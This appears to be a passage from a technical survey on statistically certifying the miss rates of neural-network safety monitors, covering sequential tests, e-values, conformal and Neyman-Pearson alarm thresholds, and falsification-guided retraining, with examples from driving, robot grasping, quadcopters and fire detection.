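| 0.25% | about 6% | about 6,000 |
| 0.30% | about 1% | about 4,000 |

The verdict can be arbitrary inside the region. In the 2017 experiments, Phan and colleagues tested two ensembles of five voting networks each on the neuron model. Both had a measured accuracy of 99.82%, and the requirement was 99.8% with the same δ of 0.001, but one ensemble passed and the other failed.

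When half of the sampled states are positive, a pass rules out miss rates of 0.6% or more, but it does not rule out rates just above the 0.4% limit that the requirement implies. Choosing one of six types of classifier after testing them all weakens the result a little further, because the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 6%.

A tester who wants the guarantee to apply to 0.2% itself can set p₀ to 0.2% and p₁ to 0.1%. A pass without misses then takes 4,589 samples, twice as many. If the tester instead narrows the region around 0.2% by reducing δ tenfold to 0.0001, a pass without misses takes about 23,000 samples, and a classifier whose error rate is in the middle of the region needs about a million on average.

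A fixed test of 2,300 samples without a miss gives an upper bound of 0.20% at 99% confidence, lower than the SPRT's 0.3%, but only if the tester chose the number 2,300 in advance and would have failed the classifier after a single miss. A classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test only 10% of the time, whereas it passes the SPRT at least 99% of the time. A tester who runs the SPRT and sees a pass at 2,300 samples cannot quote the fixed-sample bound. The SPRT passes a classifier with a true rate of 0.2% about a third of the time, so the claim that its rate is below 0.2% would be wrong far more often than 1% of the time.

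A fairer comparison is with a fixed test that has the same two risks at 0.1% and 0.3%, which needs about 10,200 samples and allows up to 18 misses. The SPRT needs about half as many samples on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and less than a quarter if the classifier never misses. *SReach* (2014), a paper on a tool for checking random hybrid systems, notes that no other sequential test has a smaller average sample size. This holds only at the two chosen rates, and *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) calls the SPRT's loss of efficiency at other rates its main drawback.

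### E-values

The SPRT requires the tester to fix both stopping limits in advance, but real tests also end because the money runs out, a robot breaks or a manager wants an answer. E-values allow for these unplanned stops. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

To test the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least r, the tester starts with E₀ = 1 and updates after every positive:

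Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × [1 + λ(r − Zₜ)],

where Zₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/(1 − r). One can think of E as the money of a gambler who bets that the classifier will not miss. If the miss rate really is r or higher, the odds are fair at best, and the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then says that the chance of E ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore look after every sample, stop for any reason and resume later. At 95% confidence, E has to reach 20.

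Wald's ratio is a special case. With r = 0.3% and λ ≈ 0.669, the update multiplies E by 0.999/0.997 after a correct answer and by one third after a miss, the same factors as in NSC. Those passes would therefore have been valid under any stopping rule. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) calls this freedom to choose when to stop the practical advantage of e-values over Wald's test.

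λ sets how much the gambler stakes. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, a test with the largest permitted λ certifies the classifier after 2,995 positives without a miss, the same number as the fixed test, but a single miss permanently reduces E to zero. With λ = 0.5, certification takes 5,993 positives if there are no misses, and each miss adds about 1,385. Since the average of several e-values is also an e-value, a tester can split the initial stake equally between these two values of λ. The combined test takes 3,530 positives if there are no misses, and it can still succeed if there are some.

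This flexibility is a disadvantage when the tester knows the schedule in advance, because a design with a few planned looks at the data can have a higher probability of detecting a real effect than an e-value (*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, 2026). A monitor that runs all the time has no such schedule, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for that case.

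E-values also work without independent samples, but this is of limited help with video. They test the hypothesis that the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, is at least r at every step. Consecutive frames easily refute this hypothesis, even if the classifier misses many people altogether, because a miss is very unlikely just after a detection. The tester should therefore still count clips or encounters rather than frames.

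### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible rates after every sample, instead of testing the rate against one limit. At 95% confidence, there is a 95% chance that every range computed during the test contains the true rate. With ordinary intervals, the 95% applies to each range separately.

The simplest method divides the permitted risk among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this with Hoeffding's inequality, giving the nth look a share of the risk proportional to 1/n². Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small miss rates, so certifying a miss rate of at most 0.1% this way takes about 19 million positives without a miss.

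Kueffner and colleagues' likelihood-ratio version needs far fewer samples. It replaces Wald's fixed p₁ with a prediction based on the results so far, computes the ratio for every candidate rate, and discards those whose ratio exceeds 1/α. With a standard starting guess, it discards every rate of 0.1% or more after about 8,060 positives without a miss. That is 2.7 times the fixed-test figure, but the tester does not have to choose a limit, a sample size or a stopping rule in advance. Kueffner and colleagues developed their complete method to estimate the behaviour of partly unknown random systems, and on that problem it needed on average 50 times fewer samples than earlier tools.

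### Recent use in robotics

Researchers in robotics have used these methods mainly to run fewer trials. Snyder and colleagues' sequential test decides which of two control programs succeeds more often. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several programs at once by directing new trials to the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, and needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other rigorous methods. Both methods compare success rates, which takes far less data than certifying a very small error rate.

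*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies e-values while a robot is moving. The robot's controller predicts its motion from an imperfect model, so it needs a safety margin. The robot starts with a large margin known to be safe. At each step, the controller measures how far the actual motion fell short of the prediction and updates an e-value for each of several smaller margins. It then switches to the smallest margin with enough evidence. In the paper's worked example, r is 10% and λ is 0.5, so each step within the margin multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each step beyond it by 0.55. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the evidence exceeds 20.

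In simulated runs through a maze, one version reduced the average margin to 52% of the original and the travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The chance of exceeding the margin was limited to 30% per step, and this version never went above that limit. Two competing methods that control only the long-run average went above the limit at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs. So few steps are enough because the 30% limit is a hundred times looser than the 0.3% in the NSC tests.

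Such a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point during the test. In one of Trakas and colleagues' examples, a simulated series of share prices, the risk for a certified margin later rose back above the limit. Their controller therefore keeps starting new tests. It uses a certified margin only while an assumed bound on how fast the risk can grow implies that the risk is still within the limit.

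## Setting the alarm threshold to keep misses below a target

The tests described so far pass or fail a classifier as it stands. A developer whose classifier misses too much can often reduce its misses without retraining, because the score contains more information than the alarm. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a network raises no alarm for a state that scores 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds an alarm for that state and for every other state that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, whether positive or negative. Because the change only adds alarms, it can never increase misses or reduce false alarms.

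### What a lower threshold costs

Phan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on four of their six models. They left out the pendulum and cruise control models, which had almost no misses to remove. The table converts their rates into counts per 10,000 test states, and the extra false alarms are calculated from the change in accuracy.

| Model | New threshold | Misses before and after | Extra false alarms | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
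|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.32 | 10 → 5 | 7 | −0.02 |
| Neuron | 0.06 | 10 → 0 | 47 | −0.37 |
| Quadcopter | 0.28 | 4 → 1 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Quadcopter | 0.16 | 4 → 0 | 16 | −0.12 |
| Helicopter | 0.33 | 3 → 2 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Powertrain | 0.34 | 33 → 21 | about 22 | −0.1 |

On the neuron model, lowering the threshold to 0.32 halves the misses and reduces accuracy by 0.02 points. Lowering it to 0.06 removes all the misses and reduces accuracy by 0.37 points. Removing the first five misses adds seven false alarms, and removing the last five adds forty more. The network gives very low scores to the states it is confidently wrong about, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags many negatives. Accepting eight false alarms to remove one miss is still worthwhile if an alarm only switches on a backup controller.

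These counts come from the same sweep used to choose the thresholds, so they are too optimistic. A developer can always eliminate the observed misses by lowering the threshold to the lowest score of any positive in the test set. This works even for a classifier that outputs random numbers.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples, about half from the class whose errors matter most. In each dataset they set the threshold so that the observed error rate on that class just met a 5% limit. The true error rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

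The remedy is to decide on a threshold-setting rule before seeing the scores, and then work out how that rule behaves over all the samples that might have been drawn.

### The conformal rule

One such rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s. The developer sets aside n positive examples that played no part in training, computes their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

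k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. The system raises an alarm on every input that scores at least this much. If k is 0, there are too few examples for the target, and the system has to raise an alarm on everything.

To prove this, suppose a new positive input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The system misses the input only if its score is among the lowest k, which has probability k/(n + 1) when there are no ties and less when there are. By the choice of k, this probability is at most α.

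The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, how its scores are distributed or how common positives are. The calculation uses only positives, so developers can collect them deliberately, as long as they are of the same kind as those the system will meet in use. Developers need negatives only to measure how many false alarms the threshold causes.

With 99 positive calibration examples and a target miss rate of 5%, k is 5. The four lowest scores fall below the threshold, so the system misses four of the 99 examples, and the probability of missing the next positive is 5/100, or exactly 5%.

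### What the average conceals

The 5% miss rate is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Once the developer has fixed the threshold, the classifier's miss rate is also fixed, and it may be above or below 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of this rate across calibration sets.

The true miss rate exceeds 5% whenever at most four of the 99 calibration scores fall below the point where the miss rate would be exactly 5%. Each score falls below that point with probability 5%, so the chance is

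Σ C(99, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(99−i) ≈ 44.5%, with i running from 0 to 4.

If a hundred factories each calibrated the same detector on their own 99 positives, their miss rates would average 5%, but about 44 factories would have a miss rate above 5%, and about five would have one above 9%.

More data narrows the spread of the true miss rate but hardly changes how often it exceeds the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target and n is the number of positives. For a 5% target, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 positives and 0.5 points with 1,999. Even with 1,999 positives, the true miss rate exceeds 5% about 49% of the time, though it exceeds 5.8% only about 5% of the time.

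The true miss rate is most likely to be far above the target when the calibration set is small. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives a case with ten examples and a 10% target, where the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 20%, twice the target, is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

Several recent papers criticise quoting the average guarantee alone. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance, because it holds for a calibration set of any size, yet an unlucky set can lead to poor results. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a corrected version of the rule that remains informative when data are few. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*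 (2026) studies the whole distribution, since its tail gives the frequency of bad calibration sets. The objection is decisive for a safety case, because a regulator approves one threshold in one product, and an average over the thresholds a manufacturer might have chosen does not guarantee that this one meets the target.

### Thresholds that hold with 95% confidence

A stricter rule limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set directly. Tong and colleagues call theirs the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, after the statisticians who first studied tests that limit one kind of error and minimise the other. "Umbrella" refers to its working with any classifier that outputs a score. Tong and colleagues number the classes the other way round, but for an alarm the rule is to take the largest k for which

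Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n−i) ≤ δ, with i running from 0 to k − 1,

and to use the k-th lowest positive score as the threshold. The sum is the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α, so the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ.

With 99 positives, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the sum is 0.6% for k = 1, 3.9% for k = 2 and 12.2% for k = 3. The rule therefore lowers k from 5 to 2. The classifier misses one calibration example instead of four, and its miss rate averages 2%.

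| Positives | k, average guarantee | Chance that true rate exceeds 5% | k, 95% confidence | Chance that true rate exceeds 5% | Average miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 38% | none possible | – | – |
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 1 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 99 | 5 | 44% | 2 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 1,999 | 100 | 49% | 84 | 4.3% | 4.2% |

The average guarantee needs at least 19 positives for a 5% target, because k must be at least 1. At 95% confidence the minimum is 59, the same number that the zero-miss formula gives for a fixed test. (Tong and colleagues also list minimums of 45 and 29 for two other settings, but they have exchanged them: a 10% limit at 95% confidence needs 29, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45.)

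The result agrees with the fixed test because the sum is the Clopper-Pearson calculation for a test with k − 1 misses. The calculation stays valid even though the developer chose the threshold on the same data. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses, so the chosen threshold can be too high only if fewer than k calibration scores lie below the single critical point. The developer must fix k in advance.

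If Phan and colleagues had decided before the NSC sweep to use the highest threshold with no misses, 10,000 states would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the joint miss probability at 95% confidence. No such bound covers a threshold like 0.34 for the powertrain, which they picked because the trade-off between misses and accuracy looked good. Certifying that threshold requires new positive states that weren't used to choose it.

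Requiring higher confidence increases false alarms by an amount that depends on how well the scores separate the classes. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, the two classes have bell-shaped score distributions two standard deviations apart, which is poor separation. Lowering the miss rate there from 5% to 2% of positives raises the false alarm rate from 36% to 52% of negatives. For a network like those in NSC, the same change would raise the false alarm rate by a fraction of a percentage point.

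Holding out positives also leaves fewer for training. In one example, Tong and colleagues predict state-led mass killings from 6,365 records, only 60 of which are positive. Their algorithm trains on 30 of the positives and sets the threshold with the other 30, which are too few to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. They suggest that a 20% limit on the miss rate might be reasonable if analysts accept false alarms on up to 40% of the negative records.

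### Partial misses and several requirements at once

A camera on a vehicle may detect three of four pedestrians, which is neither a hit nor a complete miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal rule to losses of this kind. For each calibration example, the developer computes a loss, such as the fraction of pedestrians missed. The threshold is the highest one for which

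(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest loss a single example can have. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary example that goes as badly as possible. If every loss is 0 or 1, this gives the same k as before. The guarantee is again an average, over calibration sets and over images. Each image has equal weight, so missing the only pedestrian in one image counts as much as missing all ten in another.

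Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of intestinal polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, which met the target, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points and many individual splits exceeded 10%.

The method requires that lowering the threshold never increase the loss. The fraction of missed objects meets this requirement, but the share of alarms that are false does not, because it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this property the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which is how little the result changes when one example is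 left out, so some losses that rise and fall as the threshold is lowered may still qualify.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives high-probability guarantees without this restriction. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. It computes a p-value for each hypothesis, which for misses is the probability of seeing this few misses or fewer if the hypothesis were true. It then certifies the thresholds whose hypotheses it can reject while keeping the chance of even one false rejection below δ.

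Testing a hundred thresholds with a Bonferroni correction would waste data. With 99 positives and a 5% limit, it would certify nothing, because the probability of no misses at a 5% miss rate is 0.6%, above the corrected level of 0.05%. The developer would need at least 149 positives. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developer starts at the lowest and safest threshold, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. For a plain miss rate, with exact binomial p-values and a fine grid of thresholds, this gives practically the same answer as the umbrella algorithm.

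The method is more useful when there are several requirements, such as at most 5% misses and at most 10% false alarms. It returns every threshold that meets both, and the developer can choose among them using the same data. It may also return none, a clear sign that the classifier itself needs work.

### Driver alerts and robot grasping

Robotics researchers use the conformal rule mainly because it needs few examples of dangerous situations, which are expensive to collect. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether 30 examples could be enough to tune a warning system to a 5% miss rate.

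Luo and colleagues' first application warns a driver that another vehicle is about to come too close. The Trajectron++ model forecasts where nearby road users will go. The score is the forecast distance to the nearest one, measured so that objects in the direction of travel count as closer than objects to the side. The system warns the driver if this distance falls below a threshold calibrated on situations that turned out to be unsafe. They used two public driving datasets, nuScenes with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and a Lyft dataset with about 16,000 scenes. They took one trajectory per scene because trajectories within a scene are related.

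The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. That limit is slightly looser than the one derived above because the paper's version of the rule guarantees a miss rate of at most the chosen rate plus 1/(n + 1), which adds about two percentage points with 50 examples. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

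The second application predicts whether a robot gripper will fail to pick up an object, using a network that estimates the probability of success. With the miss rate limit set to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With the limit set to 10%, it missed 10% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of the successful grasps. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's output with random numbers. The miss rate still met its limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps, so a certified miss rate is of little use unless the false alarm rate is reported with it.

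When data are scarce, some false alarms are unavoidable however good the classifier is. Luo and colleagues proved that if a warning rule uses only the rank of a new score among T unsafe examples, and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε for any distribution of scores, its false alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + T)ε.

A new unsafe input is equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks among T unsafe examples. A rule that never sounds the alarm at one or more of these ranks therefore misses at least 1/(T + 1) of unsafe inputs. To miss fewer, it must sound the alarm at random in some of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't. With 50 unsafe examples and a 1% target, at least 49% of safe situations must trigger a false alarm. With a 2% target, this lower bound is zero or less, so it no longer restricts the false alarm rate.

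Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, better than a company with a large fleet, where failures may be correlated. The shared threshold is one source of correlation, because an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate of every vehicle at once.

They consider this a minor concern in practice because, they say, the miss rate varied little between splits. But the variance they report for a 6% setting on the Lyft data, 0.0014, corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the setting. For a 2% setting, the standard deviation is 3.1 points, more than the setting itself. Part of this scatter comes from the small number of unsafe examples in each test set, but about as much would be expected from calibrating on 50 examples. This scatter supports the case for a high-probability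 guarantee.

### How many examples a guarantee needs

Luo and colleagues also claim that the conformal rule needs far fewer unsafe examples than standard statistical learning, on the order of 1/ε rather than 1/ε². They derive the 1/ε² figure from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin they call the tightest possible up to constants.

For small error rates, however, the exact binomial calculation is much tighter, as it is for a fixed test set. It needs only about ln(1/δ)/ε positives if the test allows few misses, and the umbrella algorithm can also choose the threshold with that many.

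| Target miss rate | Positives, average guarantee | Positives, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The conformal rule actually reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about three at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, whatever the target. Luo and colleagues are right that 30 detections in a row do not prove a miss rate below 5%, since a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 5% would achieve this 21% of the time. The conformal rule does not prove it either. It gives a weaker guarantee, and a developer could get the stronger one with twice as many examples.

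With any of these minimum sample sizes, the threshold is the lowest positive score, where false alarms are most frequent and one unusual example can determine the threshold. Luo and colleagues recommend using about 1.5 times as many examples as the average guarantee requires, or 29 examples for a 5% target.

### Warnings learned from flagged flights

In some tasks, people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't define it. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watched simulated quadcopter flights and stopped any that looked unsafe. Each stopped flight provides one positive example, the state at which the person intervened. The warning system compares the current state with these positive examples and with states from safe flights, and raises an alarm if the current state is close enough to a positive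 example.

Because there are so few positives, Feldman and colleagues avoid setting any aside for calibration. Instead, they leave out each flagged state in turn and measure how far it is from its nearest flagged neighbour, relative to its nearest safe one. They apply the conformal rule to these distances and prove that the average guarantee still holds. The smallest miss rate they can guarantee with N flagged flights is 1/(N + 1), which is 3.8% for 25 flights. When they calibrated ordinary classifiers on the same flights, they had to reserve 10 of the 25, which raises the minimum to 9.1%. Even so, one of these classifiers, a random forest weighted to compensate for the shortage of positives, distinguished safe from unsafe flights about as well as their method.

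In one experiment, the flight controller did not know about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of the demonstrations. Simulated crashes replaced human labels. With 25 unsafe flights and a 20% target, the joint miss probability, which is the chance that a flight becomes unsafe without a warning, is guaranteed to be at most 0.20 × 0.52, or about 10%. In 50 test flights, the system gave a warning before every potential collision. In another experiment, a person watched 200 videos of a quadcopter trying to fly through a gate and stopped 45 of them. When the system was calibrated on 30 of those 45 at a time, its average miss rate was below the target for every image representation tested.

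This guarantee counts an alarm as a success even if it comes only when the person would have intervened, which may be too late to help. To get earlier alarms, labellers can stop flights early, or the developer can mark a state several steps before the failure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead counts a warning only if it comes at least a quarter of a second before the failure. It used 50 unsafe simulated flights for training and 500 for testing, repeated on ten datasets, and the observed miss rate stayed below the target. A quarter of a second may be enough for an automatic controller, but it is roughly a pilot's reaction time.

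Many conformal monitors in robotics guarantee a limit on false alarms rather than misses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, calibrates its thresholds on successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures. Its system detected 91% of failures, but that rate is not guaranteed, and a variant that detected all of them raised false alarms very often. Buyers therefore need to know which error rate a monitor sold as "conformal" limits.

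### A fire alarm with a calibrated threshold

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, November 2026) shows these points on public data. It uses two small object detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, both already trained on D-Fire, a collection of fire and smoke images. The detectors draw boxes around suspected flames and smoke and give each box a confidence between 0 and 1. An alarm needs one score per image, and the simplest choice is the highest confidence of any box.

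On the 4,306 test images, both detectors ranked images with fire or smoke above the others almost perfectly. At a threshold of 0.5, however, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the positive images and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. At 0.25, another common setting, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. The same confidence threshold therefore gives a different miss rate in each network, and a user cannot determine that rate without labelled images.

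Sandireddy then randomly split the test images in half 200 times, each time applying the conformal rule to the positives in one half and measuring the errors in the other. For a target miss rate of 5%, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. Besides the highest confidence, Sandireddy tried a "noisy-OR" score, in which several low-confidence boxes can combine to give a higher score, and a score that ignores boxes covering less than 0.1% of the image. In all 18 combinations of detector, score and target, the average miss rate was at or just below the target. The table gives the false alarm rates.

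| Detector | Score | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | highest confidence | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | small boxes ignored | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | highest confidence | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | small boxes ignored | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Lowering the target miss rate from 5% to 1% raises the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%. Ignoring small boxes is especially harmful at the 1% target, because some of the hardest positives contain only a distant flame or a thin plume, and without those boxes the threshold has to drop almost to zero.

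The detection rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the miss rate on individual splits could exceed the target, as the theory predicts. Sandireddy names the Neyman-Pearson rule as a next step. With this many positives, the rule would add few false alarms at a 5% target.

The average over positives also hides differences between kinds of fire. At the 5% target, with the highest-confidence score, YOLOv8n detected 99.6% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% of those with smoke alone. For YOLOv5s the figures were 99.2% and 91.4%. The easy images offset the hard ones in the average, which is a problem for an early-warning system because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A developer can calibrate separately on smoke-only images and use the lower threshold, though this causes more false alarms. Each category calibrated separately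 needs its own positives, at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on average and 59 to guarantee it with 95% confidence.

For some images, no threshold helps. The four lowest-scoring positives for YOLOv8n all scored 0.00, meaning that the detector drew no box on them even at a confidence of 0.001. They included a tiny fire on the horizon, a faint plume in haze, and doubtful labels, such as steam from a power station's cooling towers marked as smoke. Four images are at least 0.09% of the positives in this test set, so meeting any miss-rate target below that would require either an alarm on every image or a detector that gives such fires a higher score.

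## Searching for missed cases and retraining on them

A lower threshold cannot catch a fire that the detector scores as zero. The classifier has to change, and developers usually change it by training it further on examples it gets wrong. If the joint miss probability is 0.1%, a tester who samples at random has to label a thousand inputs, on average, to find one miss. A falsifier is a program that searches for misses deliberately, a technique also known as adversarial sampling.

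### The adaptation loop in NSC

The 2017 precursor to NSC already retrained networks on their misses, and the 2018 version added a falsifier to find them. Phan and colleagues call the procedure falsification-guided adaptation. Each round has three steps:

1. A genetic algorithm searches the state space for states where the network's score is far from the true label.
2. The program collects every miss that the search came across and discards the false alarms.
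3. The network trains further on the collected misses, starting from its present weights.

The loop ends when a search finds no misses.

A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidates. It keeps the best ones, combines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates, and repeats. Here the best candidates are those with the lowest value of

o(s) = 1 / (8 × (F(s) − b(s))²),

where F(s) is the network's score for state s, and b(s) is 1 if the state is positive and 0 if it is negative. At the usual threshold of 0.5, o is between 0.125 and 0.5 for states that the network gets wrong and at least 0.5 for all others. A positive state with a score of 0.99 has a value of 1,250. At a score of 0.6, which still triggers an alarm, the value is 0.78. At 0.4 the state is a miss and the value is 0.35, and at 0.05 it is 0.14. The search can therefore follow falling values from states the network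 is sure about to states it is less sure about, and from there to misses.

This search works when the misses lie along the border between alarm and no alarm, as they mostly did in the NSC models. It works badly for an isolated pocket of positive states that all score near zero. The negative states around the pocket correctly score near zero too, so o is very large just outside the pocket and close to its minimum just inside, with no slope to guide the search in. The search also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating o for each candidate requires running a simulation or a solver to get its true label.

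Phan and colleagues applied the loop to the four models whose networks had misses worth removing, and tested each network on 10,000 random states after every round. For the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter models, the number of misses the falsifier found fell from hundreds or thousands to zero. The misses among the random test states also disappeared within 5 to 10 rounds, while false alarms increased slightly.

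For the powertrain network, by contrast, the falsifier kept finding about 70 misses per round, and the loop had not reached its stopping condition after 150 rounds. The joint miss probability had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89% of all states. Per 10,000 states, that is 18 fewer misses and 241 more false alarms, or about 13 more false alarms for each miss avoided. Lowering the threshold to 0.34 had removed 12 of the 33 misses and added about 22 false alarms, roughly two for each miss avoided. This comparison slightly favors the threshold because the easiest misses are removed first, but lowering it is still worth trying before retraining. Progress may have been slow because a network with thirty hidden neurons cannot fit the powertrain's border closely enough, so correcting misses in one place creates new ones elsewhere.

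### The convergence theorem

Phan and colleagues also prove a theorem about the loop, which rests on two assumptions:

- After every round, the network classifies all positive training states correctly, and its rate of false alarms on the training states is no higher than on new states.
- The falsifier finds a miss whenever one exists.

Let FNₖ be the set of all misses that remain after round k. The theorem says that, for every η between 0 and 1,

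Pr(FNₖ converges to the empty set as k → ∞) ≥ 1 − η.

Since η can be arbitrarily small, this amounts to a probability of 1.

The proof starts from Vapnik's bound. With probability at least 1 − η, the error rate on new states exceeds the rate on the training states by at most a penalty that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Phan and colleagues split both error rates into misses and false alarms. By the first assumption, the classifier has no misses on the training states, and its false alarms are no more frequent there than on new states. The false-alarm terms can therefore be dropped from the bound, so the probability of a miss on a new state is at most the penalty. By the second assumption, the falsifier can keep adding misses to the training set, which reduces the penalty, until no misses remain.

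Phan and colleagues concede that the assumptions may be hard to guarantee in practice. The second is stronger than it looks. For a network that never raises an alarm, finding a miss means finding a state from which danger is reachable. A falsifier that found a miss whenever one existed would therefore solve the reachability problem, which is undecidable for most hybrid systems. A genetic algorithm cannot guarantee that it will find every such miss. If a developer did have a perfect falsifier, an unsuccessful search would prove that no misses remained, without learning theory.

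Complete searches are possible in special cases. For example, the retraining loop of Solanki and colleagues ends only when dReal has proved that no violation is left. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes related work on drones by Yel and others, which uses network verification to locate regions where a learned monitor might produce misses. The method supports only networks with sigmoid units.

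The proof would still fail with a perfect falsifier, because Vapnik's bound requires training states drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will work. The falsifier picks states because the previous network got them wrong. Only the original random states count towards the bound, and retraining does not add to them. Even if the falsifier's states did count, the bound would be of little practical use. At 70 misses per round, a falsifier would need more than 15 million rounds to bring the penalty down to 0.2 percentage points, even for the small pendulum network.

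The last step of the proof also wrongly treats a miss probability that tends to zero as equivalent to an empty set of misses. A straight line across a two-dimensional state space contains infinitely many states, but a uniform random draw lands on it with probability zero. If the misses were exactly the states on that line, the miss probability would be zero, but a controller that held the machine on the line would encounter only misses. A probability can also approach zero without reaching it. If each round halved the region of misses, the falsifier would still find one every time and the loop would never end.

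The theorem also does not limit false alarms. A network that raises an alarm on every state has no misses, so the retraining loop could produce such a network and still converge as the theorem guarantees. The powertrain network moved partway toward this, with six times as many false alarms as before. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, which are encouraging for three models and much less so for the fourth.

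### Why a search gives no error rate

A random test bounds the miss rate because the tester can calculate how likely a bad classifier is to pass. Nobody can do this for a genetic algorithm, because its chance of overlooking a given set of misses is unknown. Suppose 1% of the positives lie in an isolated pocket with scores near zero. A random test of 299 positives would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the pocket. A falsifier could examine a hundred thousand states along the alarm border and never enter it. Cairoli and colleagues make a similar point about falsifiers for whole control systems, such as Breach and S-TaLiRo. If the tool finds no violation, the outcome is "unknown", and they treat it pessimistically.

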